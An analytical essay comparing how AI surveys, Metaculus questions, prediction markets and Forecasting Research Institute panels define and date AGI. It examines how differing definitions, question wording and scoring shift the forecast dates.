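Raising the share of tasks AI must be able to do from 90% to 99% doubled the expected wait, from 25 years to 50. Respondents thought AI could already do about 21.5% of tasks in 2018, so they expected the next 68 percentage points to take 25 years and the nine after that to take another 25, which would make progress measured in tasks seven or eight times slower in the second period. Requiring a single system to do all these tasks mattered much less. It added 7.5 years at 90% and nothing to the median at 99%, though it added about six years at 99% when Gruetzemacher and colleagues combined the respondents' fitted curves.

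The survey did not ask about the last 1% of tasks, which a milestone such as "every task" includes. Consistent respondents would date that milestone no earlier than the 99% one, and some doubted that even 99% was possible. Fifteen people gave at least one answer of more than 5,000 years, which the researchers treated as "never". All 15 did so for both 99% milestones, but only six did for 90% of tasks by many systems and five for 50%. The researchers left these answers out of the numerical results, so the 99% dates come from the more optimistic respondents.

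The 25-year gap may still be somewhat exaggerated. Respondents saw the shares in ascending order on successive pages, so they knew that each milestone was harder than the last. This helped keep their dates in the right order, unlike those of the AI Impacts groups, who never saw the two milestones together. But someone who has just written "25 years" for 90% may feel they should write a clearly larger number for 99%, and medians of 10, 25 and 50 suggest that many people chose round numbers. Asking a different random group about each share would show whether the gap remains when respondents can't compare the shares.

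An older and much smaller poll with a similar design asked 21 participants at a 2009 conference on AGI to date several milestones. Müller and Bostrom report 50% dates that varied by 15 years depending on the milestone: 2030 for passing a third-grade school exam, 2040 for passing the Turing test (holding a conversation that people can't tell from a human's) and 2045 for research worthy of a Nobel Prize.

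Even so, Gruetzemacher's dates cannot simply be carried over to other surveys, because differences in the sample and the question format can also move a date. Gruetzemacher's 90% milestone for many systems closely resembles Zhang and colleagues' HLMI, and the two surveys took place only about a year apart, but their dates, 2043 and 2060, differ by 17 years. Gruetzemacher's sample included 45 people from a conference on human-level AI, who tended to give earlier dates than the other respondents. Everyone in the sample named years for fixed probabilities, which also produces earlier dates, while Zhang and colleagues asked only some of their respondents to do so.

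### How the shared label misleads readers

Gruetzemacher and colleagues dated five milestones, so anyone who wants one HLMI date from their survey has to choose among them. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a forum post about a forecasting tournament on existential risk, gives 2068, which matches the combined curve for many systems doing 99% of tasks. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a list that the group updated until January 2024, gives 2074, which matches the combined curve for one system doing 99% of tasks. The 90% milestones would have given about 2043 for many systems and 2051 for one.

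The forum post marks three forecasts as approximately "HLMI", but Gruetzemacher's 2068 is for 99% of tasks, Zhang's 2060 is for more than 90% and AI Impacts' 2061 is for all of them. Listed together, they look like three independent estimates that roughly agree. AI Impacts warns on its page that surveys define HLMI differently, and quotes many of the definitions, but its main table has a single column for the 50% date. For the 2009 poll, that column shows only the Turing test date.

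Descriptions of the survey for 2025 vary too. The question's wording was "every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers". The AI Futures Project summarised this as AIs being better than humans at every cognitive task, which drops the cost condition. Epoch AI, in a post written with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest, gave the AI Impacts definition instead and added that it seemed to include robotics. A reader of that post would conclude that half the forecasters expected machines to outperform nurses and plumbers by 2030, but the milestone they dated included no physical work. Epoch AI also writes that 90% of respondents expected HLMI by 2040. This means that 90% of respondents saw at least a 50% chance of HLMI by then, not that the group saw a 90% chance.

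The most consequential mix-up is in RAND's 2026 report. In the summary, Sarma and colleagues correctly describe the AI Impacts milestone as machines outperforming humans at every task. But in the chapter on forecasting methods, they write that the date changed by more than 69 years when AI Impacts asked about full automation of labor instead of machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That wording is Müller and Bostrom's, and the AI Impacts survey did not use it.

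AI Impacts found a long gap between the date when machines could do every task and the later date when they could do every occupation. This is strange, because machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. The substitution makes the gap look natural, since one would expect machines to master most professions at a typical level long before they could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. A policymaker who relied on the chapter would also take 2047 as the date for an easier milestone than the one respondents had in mind. If respondents had been asked about Müller and Bostrom's milestone, their date should have been 2047 or earlier.

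### Where expectations have moved since

The surveys from 2012 to 2019 are now mainly useful as evidence about definitions. AI Impacts' HLMI date shifted by 13 years between 2022 and 2023 while the wording stayed the same, which is the clearest sign of how far researchers' views have moved. Later forecasts use different wordings and respondents. Forecasters on Metaculus have answered a copy of the 2025 survey's question, and their estimate for the *year of machine intelligence outperforming humans* has stood at April 2028, about two years earlier than the survey's median.

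The volunteers in the survey for 2025 forecast that year's benchmark scores fairly well, which the AI Futures Project says would naively put HLMI on track for 2030. But respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it sooner, so accuracy on the benchmarks gives little reason to prefer the earlier dates.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median date of 2050 for AGI from a standing panel of experts, 20 years later than the 2025 survey. This date assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Like the 2025 survey's definition, the panel's covers only non-physical work. It is easier to meet in one respect, because AI needs to do only 90% of the tasks in each occupation, but harder in another, because AI must beat professionals at the 90th percentile. Either milestone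 could come first, and differences in who answered probably explain much of the gap between the dates.

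## Metaculus's two questions about general AI

Metaculus has to settle its questions eventually, so it needs tests that a system either passes or fails, whereas a survey can use a phrase like "most professions". Two Metaculus questions have been open since 2020, one on the date of the first "weakly general" AI system and one on the date of the first "general" one. About 1,800 people have answered the first question and 1,900 the second, and commentators often quote the forecasts as dates for AGI.

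### How Metaculus combines forecasts

Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains that anyone can sign up, make a forecast and revise it later. For a question about a date, each forecaster spreads their probability over the possible dates. Metaculus combines these forecasts into a "Community Prediction", a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The site shows the median date and the dates at which the combined forecast reaches 25% and 75%, so half of the probability lies between those two dates. Forecasters can put some probability beyond the end of the scale. In early 2025, they gave a 1.7% chance that the first general system would arrive after 2199.

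Metaculus users state their probabilities directly and receive a score when an administrator resolves the question. This differs from a prediction market, where people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens and the price serves as a forecast. Both questions about general AI were still open in the second half of 2026, so they had not yet produced any scores. Metaculus forecasters have done well on near-term political and economic events, but that record may not carry over to a question that stays open for decades.

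Metaculus compares its resolution criteria to a legal contract. Administrators follow the written text wherever they can. If events don't fit the text or its assumptions, administrators can declare the question ambiguous or annul it, and then nobody receives a score.

### The tests for each system

In January 2020, Metaculus opened *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020; the site gives only the author's first name), which set four tests that a typical college-educated person could easily pass. The question about general AI followed in August 2020, with tests that only some humans need to be able to pass. Metaculus describes the Turing test for this second question, and Longterm Wiki, a reference site that reproduces a post by Alvin Ånestrand, gives the thresholds for the other three tests.

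| | "Weakly general" system | "General" system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots | Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to catch it out and participants can send text, images and audio |
| Language and knowledge | Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, puzzles such as what "it" means in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big" | On MMLU, a benchmark covering many academic subjects, score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average |
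| Maths and programming | Match the 75th percentile of students on the maths section of the SAT, a US college admissions exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Solve at least 90% of the problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt |
| Games and physical work | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or do something equivalent |

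Both questions require a single unified system to pass all four tests, so a bundle of separate programs, each built for one test, does not count. For example, a weakly general system should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or say what it sees while playing the game.

Only the question about "general" AI requires physical work, programming and broad academic knowledge, and its Turing test is longer and covers more media. But the "weakly general" question has two requirements that the general one lacks, an Atari game and a limit on SAT exams in the training data. A system trained on hundreds of SAT exams could therefore pass every test for a "general" system and still not count as "weakly general". Despite the names, forecasters can put either milestone first without contradicting themselves.

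### How the two dates have moved

In early 2020 the median date for the weakly general system was 2050, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. Sarma and colleagues put the 2020 median for the general system at about 2070, so the two dates were about 20 years apart. The median for the weakly general system later fell from October 2042 to January 2026 within about a year.

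Since then, the forecast dates have moved both earlier and later. The table shows both forecasts as Metaculus displayed them on three different days, with the range containing the middle half of the probability in brackets where the site showed it.

| When | Weakly general system | General system | Gap between medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 to June 2045) | 5.7 years |
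| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 (November 2026 to March 2032) | February 2033 (March 2029 to June 2041) | 4.6 years |
| Second half of 2026 | 3 September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) | 8 November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) | 3.2 years |

The general question's median was April 2030 in early 2025, so it moved more than three years later during that year and then most of the way back. Between the last two rows, the Metaculus forecast moved 27 months earlier for the general system and less than ten months earlier for the weakly general one.

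The gap between the two questions' forecast dates has shrunk from about 20 years to about three, but it has grown in proportion to the wait. In 2020, forecasters expected to wait about 30 years for the weakly general system and 50 for the general one, which is less than twice as long. In the second half of 2026, forecasters expected to wait roughly one year and four years, which is about four times as long. The weaker question's tests look almost achievable, while the general question's tests still include one that depends on robots.

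Metaculus's weaker question used to be titled "Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known", and an older market on the betting site Manifold quotes that title. Administrators have also clarified the Loebner test. Because judges in past Loebner contests gave the chatbots Winograd schemas, Metaculus assumes reasonably well-informed judges who try to catch the system out, which is a harder test than the casual chat a forecaster might have pictured.

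### An old game, a defunct contest and a missing volunteer

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four tests for a weakly general system as passed. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that he credited GPT-3 with passing the Winograd schemas, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test. By his count, the date of "weakly general AI" depended on the one remaining test, a 1984 Atari game that has little to do with what most people want from AI. The game is hard for learning programs because the player must do many things right before scoring any points.

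The other three tests may be less settled than that. The SAT condition limits what a system may have trained on, and AI companies rarely publish their training data. A current model may well have seen more than ten SAT exams, and then a perfect score wouldn't count. Mollick's three passes also come from three different models, whereas Metaculus requires one system to pass every test. Newer models can presumably do what older ones did, but someone would still have to show that a single model passes them all.

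The Turing test is awkward for a different reason, which is that the Loebner Prize no longer runs, so a developer can't enter the contest and win. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this is the hardest of the four tests because it is the only one with an opponent, a judge who can keep looking for weaknesses. Commercial chatbots are also easy to spot for reasons unrelated to intelligence. For example, a judge could ask for instructions for making a chemical weapon, and the chatbot would politely refuse in a way that few people would. To pass, a developer would have to build a version that pretends to be a person, and AI companies have little reason to sell one.

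The milestone's date also depends on whether anyone wants to run the tests. A laboratory could probably train an existing model further on the game and the puzzles today and try all four tests, but the work would cost money and produce a system of no particular use. Metaculus dates the milestone from the public announcement, so a system does not count as "weakly general", however capable it is, if nobody tests it and announces the result.

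The difficulty of finding someone to run the tests could explain why the weaker question's median stayed about two years away. It was May 2027 in mid-2025, October 2027 in October 2025 and June 2028 in June 2026. If the main obstacle were ability, one would expect the date to get closer as AI improved. But suppose the obstacle is finding someone to run the tests, and the chance of doing so is 29% in any year. The chance of going two years without a volunteer is then 0.71 × 0.71, or about 50%, so the median is always about two years away. The most recent forecast doesn't fit this pattern, because its median is only about a year away.

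The Atari game alone doesn't seem to have made the forecast date later. In late 2025 the median answer to Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) was April 2026, even though that question allows the system less than 30 minutes, compared with 100 hours in the question about a weakly general system. Only 62 people contributed to the forecast, and learning to play may not mean exploring all 24 rooms. But the date was still a year and a half earlier than the one forecast in October 2025 for the weakly general system. Forecasters must have expected some other condition to take longer, or they weren't thinking about the conditions.

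### Do forecasters answer the criteria or the title?

In online discussions, some critics of the two questions have long suspected that forecasters aren't thinking about the written criteria, and are instead forecasting "AGI" as they personally imagine it. They say the dates make no sense given the criteria. Other critics expect most forecasters to follow the criteria, since Metaculus scores them on nothing else, but object that readers hear "AGI" and picture a machine that could do anyone's job, which the tests don't require.

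Some people do read the detailed criteria. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet on No because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system. That market's outcome depended on agreement among "industry experts", so the trader applied Metaculus's criteria even though they weren't binding. The forecast for the weaker question has stayed two years away, which also fits forecasters knowing that nobody has run the tests.

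The recent change in the general question's forecast fits better with forecasters answering its title than its criteria. The median date moved more than two years earlier over a few months in 2026. The test that most clearly separates this question from the weaker one is assembling a model car, so forecasters following the criteria would have needed a reason to expect capable robots much sooner. They may have had one, for instance if they thought better AI would speed up robotics research. But forecasters who were just impressed by new AI systems would also have moved their dates earlier.

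Weak incentives make it easier for forecasters to answer a question's title rather than its resolution criteria. A careless forecast about general AI may not get a bad score for many years, while one about next month's election gets it next month. Until the AI question is scored, the site's median will include the careless forecast.

How the date should be quoted depends on whether forecasters follow the question's criteria or its title. If they follow the criteria, "November 2030" is the median date for a system that passes an exam, a programming test and a long conversation, and can put together a model Ferrari. It may be a useful forecast of that, but a newspaper that calls it the date of AGI is describing a different event. If forecasters follow the title, the date does refer to AGI, but nearly 1,900 forecasters each had their own idea of what AGI is, and readers can't find out what those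 ideas were. A mixture of the two groups is even harder to interpret. If half the forecasters had the tests in mind and said 2028, while the other half imagined a machine that replaces all workers and said 2036, the median would lie somewhere between the dates of two different events. Metaculus warns that forecasts are poorly informative when careful readers understand a question differently.

Some Manifold users doubt that the two readings will coincide even when the question resolves. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* will pay out on Yes if the market's creator thinks the system that settles the general question isn't general enough to be called AGI. Its price implied a 76% chance of this, but only seven people had traded, so the figure is little more than the opinion of a few enthusiasts.

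### Do checkable tests make dates earlier?

Sarma and colleagues offer an explanation for why forecasting sites tend to give earlier dates than expert surveys. A site needs concrete criteria to settle a question, and these cover less than the broad idea of "reaching AGI". Narrower criteria are easier to meet, so the dates are likely to be earlier.

By the rule of order, the argument works if any system that reaches the broad milestone must also pass the tests. This isn't true for either Metaculus question. Many definitions of AGI cover only mental work, and no common definition limits the number of SAT exams in the training data or requires a developer to run four particular tests and publish the result. Each added requirement either makes the date later or leaves it unchanged.

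Criteria can therefore make a forecast date earlier or later. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that the general question could be too strict in one way and too lenient in another. Robotics lags behind other AI, so the model car requirement could make the question harder to satisfy than building an AI that does remote office work. But the tests involve no long projects or new scientific ideas, so a system could pass them all and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

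The general question's median is November 2030, while the AI researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed gave 2047 for machines that can do every task. That gap seems to support Sarma and colleagues, but the researchers are a different group of people and answered in 2023, so a comparison within Metaculus is more informative. Its forecasters' median for machines that outperform people at every cognitive task has stood at April 2028. That is earlier than all three medians for the general system in the table, even though "every cognitive task" is far broader than four tests and much harder to check. The most likely reason is that one of the four tests is assembling a model car.

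The median for the weakly general system is stranger. It was June 2028 in June 2026 and September 2027 later that year, within months of the date for every cognitive task, although school maths, an old video game and a convincing conversation should be possible years before a machine can beat people at all mental work. Perhaps different people answered the two questions, or answered them at different times. Forecasters may also have set a much later date for the weaker milestone in case nobody runs the tests, or treated both labels as names for roughly the same thing. In any of these cases, making the target narrow and checkable didn't bring the date forward by much.

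The choice of forecasters can matter more than the choice of definition. 80,000 Hours lists several groups that forecast AGI using the general question's definition. In 2022, 33 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on political events, gave a 25% chance by about 2048. A year later Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters with a strong interest in AI, gave about 28% by 2030. The release of ChatGPT between the two forecasts accounts for some of the difference. But both groups used the same criteria, so checkable criteria alone evidently don't produce early dates.

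### Markets that pay out on an announcement

A company's announcement that it has built AGI is the easiest event to check, because no one has to test the system or agree on a definition. Polymarket and Kalshi, two sites where people bet real money, have offered markets on whether OpenAI will make such an announcement.

The price of such a market measures the chance that a particular company will make a particular statement before a deadline. A company could make the statement early for publicity, or keep quiet about a system that meets most definitions of AGI because it fears regulation. Until April 2026, OpenAI also had to consider its contract with Microsoft, under which declaring AGI had legal consequences. Dropping that clause could have changed the chance of an announcement without any change in the technology.

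Prices are also distorted because traders' money is tied up until the market closes. If they could earn 4% a year elsewhere, a share certain to pay a dollar in three years is worth only about 89 cents today, unless the site pays interest. Sarma and colleagues add that people with a stake in AI companies might try to manipulate prices, which is easiest where few people trade.

In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 1% chance that a major AI laboratory would claim during 2025 to have developed AGI. Another Metaculus question was whether OpenAI would claim, within 30 days of releasing GPT-5, that the model was AGI. OpenAI did not. These questions are about as easy to check as AGI questions can be, and forecasters still thought a claim very unlikely, so an event can be easy to verify without being likely to happen soon.

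A market that requires a real AGI as well as an announcement still has to define AGI. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* was to pay out if somebody created and publicly announced a system that could in theory perform any intellectual task a human can. In April 2025 it stood at 5%. The market's creator later deleted their account, so Manifold's moderators had to choose a definition after people had placed their bets. In the comments, one moderator weighed a very demanding Turing test against a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that could take over an office job, and expected the remote worker to be harder to achieve. The moderator had bet heavily on No and leaned towards the Turing test to avoid looking biased. But many traders seemed to have bet on No because they thought the creator would never accept a Turing test. Until the moderators decided, the price depended partly on which definition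 traders expected them to choose.

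## The Forecasting Research Institute's panels

Metaculus settles its questions about general AI with written tests, while the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that runs forecasting tournaments and expert surveys, has relied on people's judgment. In its 2022 tournament, the AGI question depended on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say that AGI existed. In its current expert panel, the question depends on whether most members agree that AGI exists. The institute also asked the same groups about other milestones, so their answers show how far a forecast moves when the milestone changes.

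### Bostrom's verdict and a growth rate

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants: 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI and on other dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their forecasts. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward it, so for distant questions the institute used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. Participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, so their forecasts reflect what they thought then and are a poor guide to what will happen now.

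One question was whether Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed by 2030, 2050 or 2100. Another was whether the world's real GDP in any year up to 2100 would exceed its highest level in any earlier full year by more than 15%, so a rebound from a slump would not count. An economy growing at 15% a year doubles about every five years. The table gives the median answers from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the institute's account of the AI questions.

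| Milestone | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% |
| World growth above 15% in some year by 2100 | 2.75% | 19% |

The superforecasters thought Bostrom's affirmation was 27 times as likely to happen by 2100 as a year of 15% growth. A straight line between their probabilities for 2050 and 2100 puts the 50% date for the affirmation at about 2077. The growth milestone has no median date because they thought it so unlikely to happen this century.

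A superforecaster who held both median views would give growth above 15% a 2.75% chance and AGI a 74.8% chance. Even if all the fast growth came with AGI, it would occur in only 3.7% of the futures that have AGI. The same calculation with the expert medians gives at most 22%. Late arrival explains part of this, since an AGI that Bostrom recognises in 2095 has little time to speed up the economy. The superforecasters may also have expected AGI to be expensive or slow to spread, or thought that 15% growth was unattainable whatever the technology.

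A third question was when "advanced AI" would arrive, defined as a single system passing four tests. The tests closely resemble Metaculus's tests for a general system, but the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* replaces the model car. The experts' median was 2046. The superforecasters' median was 2060, earlier than their date of about 2077 for convincing Bostrom, and they gave no date this century for very fast growth.

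A question that depends on one person's opinion is easy to settle but hard to interpret. Forecasters had to guess what Bostrom counts as AGI, how much evidence he would need and whether he would say so publicly. Bostrom was born in 1973, so a question that runs to 2100 also needs a rule for who would decide after his death.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that, after months of discussion, neither the experts nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other group's views on the main questions about threats to humanity. The superforecasters' forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive moved closer together, while those of the nine AI experts who answered that question moved further apart. Later results give little reason to prefer one group's dates, since the two groups did about equally well overall on the 38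 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*).

### The same event with and without the name "transformative AI"

Between November 2022 and February 2023 the institute sent participants a follow-up survey, this time without teams or rewards for accuracy. The survey defined AGI as a scenario in which "cheap AI systems are fully substitutable for human labor", or in which AI causes a comparably profound transformation, and transformative AI as a scenario in which world GDP in some year exceeds 115% of its previous peak. The tournament's growth question was about the same GDP event, and the follow-up survey repeated that question without mentioning AI.

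| Milestone in the follow-up survey | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 25% |
| "Transformative AI" (growth above 15%) by 2070 | 3.8% | 16% |
| Growth above 15% by 2100 | 3% | 10% |

The experts' forecasts in the last two rows are inconsistent. Their median probability that growth exceeds 15% was 16% by 2070 but 10% by 2100, even though anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The same number of people answered both questions (78 superforecasters and 58 experts), so they were almost certainly the same people. In that case, some experts must have contradicted themselves, because if each had given 2100 at least as high a probability as 2070, the median for 2100 would have been at least as high too.

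The most likely reason is that the name "transformative AI" supplies a cause, which makes the event easier to imagine than a bare statistic about GDP would. Tversky and Kahneman studied mistakes of this kind. The label alone seems to have raised the experts' estimate by more than half, even though the event had 30 fewer years to happen.

The AGI answers also depended on wording. Among the superforecasters who took the follow-up survey, those who had answered the Bostrom question gave a 21% chance that he would affirm AGI's existence by 2050. Interpolating linearly between that and their 2100 figure gives about 43% by 2070, compared with 13% for AGI under the follow-up definition. The two forecasts can be consistent, because "fully substitutable for human labor" includes physical work and Bostrom might accept less.

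The answers to the statement "AGI will arise within the next 50 years" are harder to justify. About 38% of superforecasters agreed with it, but only 26% had given AGI at least an even chance by 2070, two years before the 50 years would end. Among experts, 61% agreed and 36% had given at least an even chance. The institute concluded that forecasters' views appeared inconsistent. The statement didn't define AGI, so some respondents may have had a looser idea of it in mind.

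### The panel's definition of AGI

In June 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts new questions to the same people in repeated surveys, called waves. The panel includes more than 300 experts, among them computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included a question about AGI. As the Forecasting Research Institute defined it, AGI is a commercially available AI system that meets several conditions:

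- Human standard: it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, someone better than nine in ten people in the same job. The standard is fixed at 2025 performance, so it does not rise if workers become more productive by using AI themselves.
- Occupations: it does this in every occupation that is mainly non-physical, in all sectors. One stubborn occupation is enough to hold up the milestone.
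- Tasks: in each of those occupations, it wins on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Cost: running it costs at most five times as much as equivalent human labour.

A system could meet all these conditions and replace hardly anyone. Suppose a lawyer's work consists of 50 non-physical tasks. AGI has to beat excellent lawyers at 45 of them, and the other five might include the ones clients care about most. It could also cost up to five times as much as a lawyer, and at that price few firms would use it even for the 45. AI Impacts, by contrast, required machines to be cheaper than people. The panel's milestone therefore concerns capability, except that the system must be on sale, which excludes any that a company keeps to itself.

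A footnote in the institute's post gives a second definition: the first year in which an AI system on the market beats the best human performance at the great majority of non-physical tasks. The footnote is attached to the words "AGI timelines" in the opening summary, so it appears to describe the same question, but it defines a different milestone. It sets a higher standard, top human performance, but has no cost limit and does not require success in every occupation. Either milestone could come first. The detailed definition is safer to cite with the dates because it appears directly above the results. Quoting the footnote beside the year 2050 may attach that date to an event the panel wasn't asked about.

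### From 2050 to about 2057

Panellists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year they expected this if it happened. The median expert gave an 80% chance. Assuming it happened, the median expert gave a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047 on the same assumption.

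The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree this century. Multiplying each conditional probability by 0.8 accounts for that chance.

| By | Chance, if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2057 or 2058 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. On a straight line between the 50% at 2050 and the 75% at 2065, that happens seven and a half years after 2050. The real curve probably flattens over those years, which would make the date slightly earlier. The 75% date moves much further, from 2065 to around 2091 on a straight line between 2065 and 2100, because an overall chance of 75% needs a conditional chance of almost 94%. The superforecasters' 50% date would move from 2047 to about 2054 if their forecasts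 were spread out like the experts'.

This calculation treats the two medians as the views of one person, and they may come from different people. Suppose three panellists give these answers:

| Panellist | Agreement before 2100 | Agreement by 2050, if before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 27% |
| B | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 27% |

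Multiplying the medians gives 40%, but the median of the three overall chances is 27%. With other answers, the product could be too low instead. The multiplication is exact if the panellists most confident of agreement this century also expect it soonest, because the same person then gives the median answer to both questions. That is plausible for AI forecasts, so 2057 is probably a reasonable estimate, but only the individual answers could confirm it.

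Conditional medians also give sceptics surprising influence. Suppose one panellist sees a 10% chance of agreement before 2100 and thinks it would come in the 2090s if at all. That panellist's answer counts as much towards the 2050 figure as the answer of someone who is certain of agreement in the 2030s.

### Other milestones from the same panel

In the same wave, panellists forecast when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. These dates are not conditional, so the comparable expert forecast for AGI is 2057 or 2058. The gap of more than 25 years may be because a system could handle a day's programming and still fail at many other kinds of office work.

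The eight-hour question uses a benchmark from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates an AI's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take people. When the survey opened, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, a little more than doubling in about eight months. Going from 3.4 hours to eight is also a little more than a doubling, but the experts expected it to take at least three years. Together, these forecasts imply that progress would become more than four times slower after 2026.

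On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of three hours and six minutes, most of the way to the experts' figure for the end of the year. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters underestimated progress most and AI experts underestimated it less. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that, in an earlier wave, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, found by AI agents. One early success doesn't show that a 60% forecast was unreasonable, but together these results suggest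 that the panel's date for AGI is more likely to be too late than too early.

The eight-hour milestone may be difficult to date even though it depends on a number. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. A benchmark can settle a question only while it still contains tasks hard enough to separate one model from the next.

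Panellists also forecast AI's impact by 2040 on the "Technological Richter Scale", which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 8 is a "technology of the century", like electricity, Level 9 is a "technology of the millennium", like agriculture, and Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave Level 8 a 35% chance, Level 9 24% and Level 10 11%. Levels 9 and 10 combined give a 35% chance, in the experts' view, that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040. From the table above, the overall chance that the panel will agree by then that AGI exists is only about 22%. The comparison is rough because the 35% is an average and the 22% is calculated from medians.

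In the 2022 tournament, forecasters thought the economic milestone was far less likely than AGI, but here they think the societal one is more likely than AGI. This is probably because the economic milestone is stricter. A year of 15% growth is an extreme event that statisticians can check, whereas forecasters can decide for themselves how much change makes a technology comparable to agriculture. Forecasters therefore don't always expect an impact milestone to come after a capability milestone, even if they think technology takes decades to spread.

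### The dispute over the scenario question

The first LEAP survey described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030: slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer on its own. When Murphy and colleagues published the results in November 2025, they wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed that the survey had not asked for this probability. Another forum writer, titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, distinguished three questions that the report had confused:

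- How likely is rapid progress? The main text presented 23% as the answer to this.
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice in 2030? A footnote described the question in roughly this way.
- What percentage of panellists will choose "rapid" in 2030? This is what the survey asked.

The answers can differ even if the forecaster reasons perfectly. In an example from titotal, a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance and thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid and a 20% chance if it isn't. The forecaster should then give a 36% chance (0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%) that the panel chooses "rapid". Predicting the percentage of panellists who choose "rapid" is a third question. Someone who is sure that 40% of panellists will choose "rapid" and 60% "moderate" should answer 40%, even though they think "rapid" has no chance of being the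 most common choice.

The best answer also depends on how the institute scores it. Suppose the forecaster expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% otherwise. If the penalty grows with the square of the error, as it does in LEAP, the best answer is the probability-weighted average of the two outcomes, 36%. If the penalty grows in proportion to the error, the best answer is the more likely outcome, 20%. As titotal points out, hardly anyone would work this out during a long survey.

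A forecaster who answers 23% could hold very different beliefs about the chance of rapid progress. If they expect the 90% and 20% shares above, they must think the chance is only about 4%. If they expect every panellist to recognise what happened, they think it is 23%. If they expect only 60% of panellists to recognise rapid progress, and nobody to see it when it hasn't happened, they think it is 38%.

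Some respondents probably didn't answer the question as written either. It was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and it didn't repeat at the end what respondents were supposed to estimate. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, admitted misreading it. If some panellists gave their own probability of rapid progress and others predicted a vote, the average mixes the two, and nobody can separate them.

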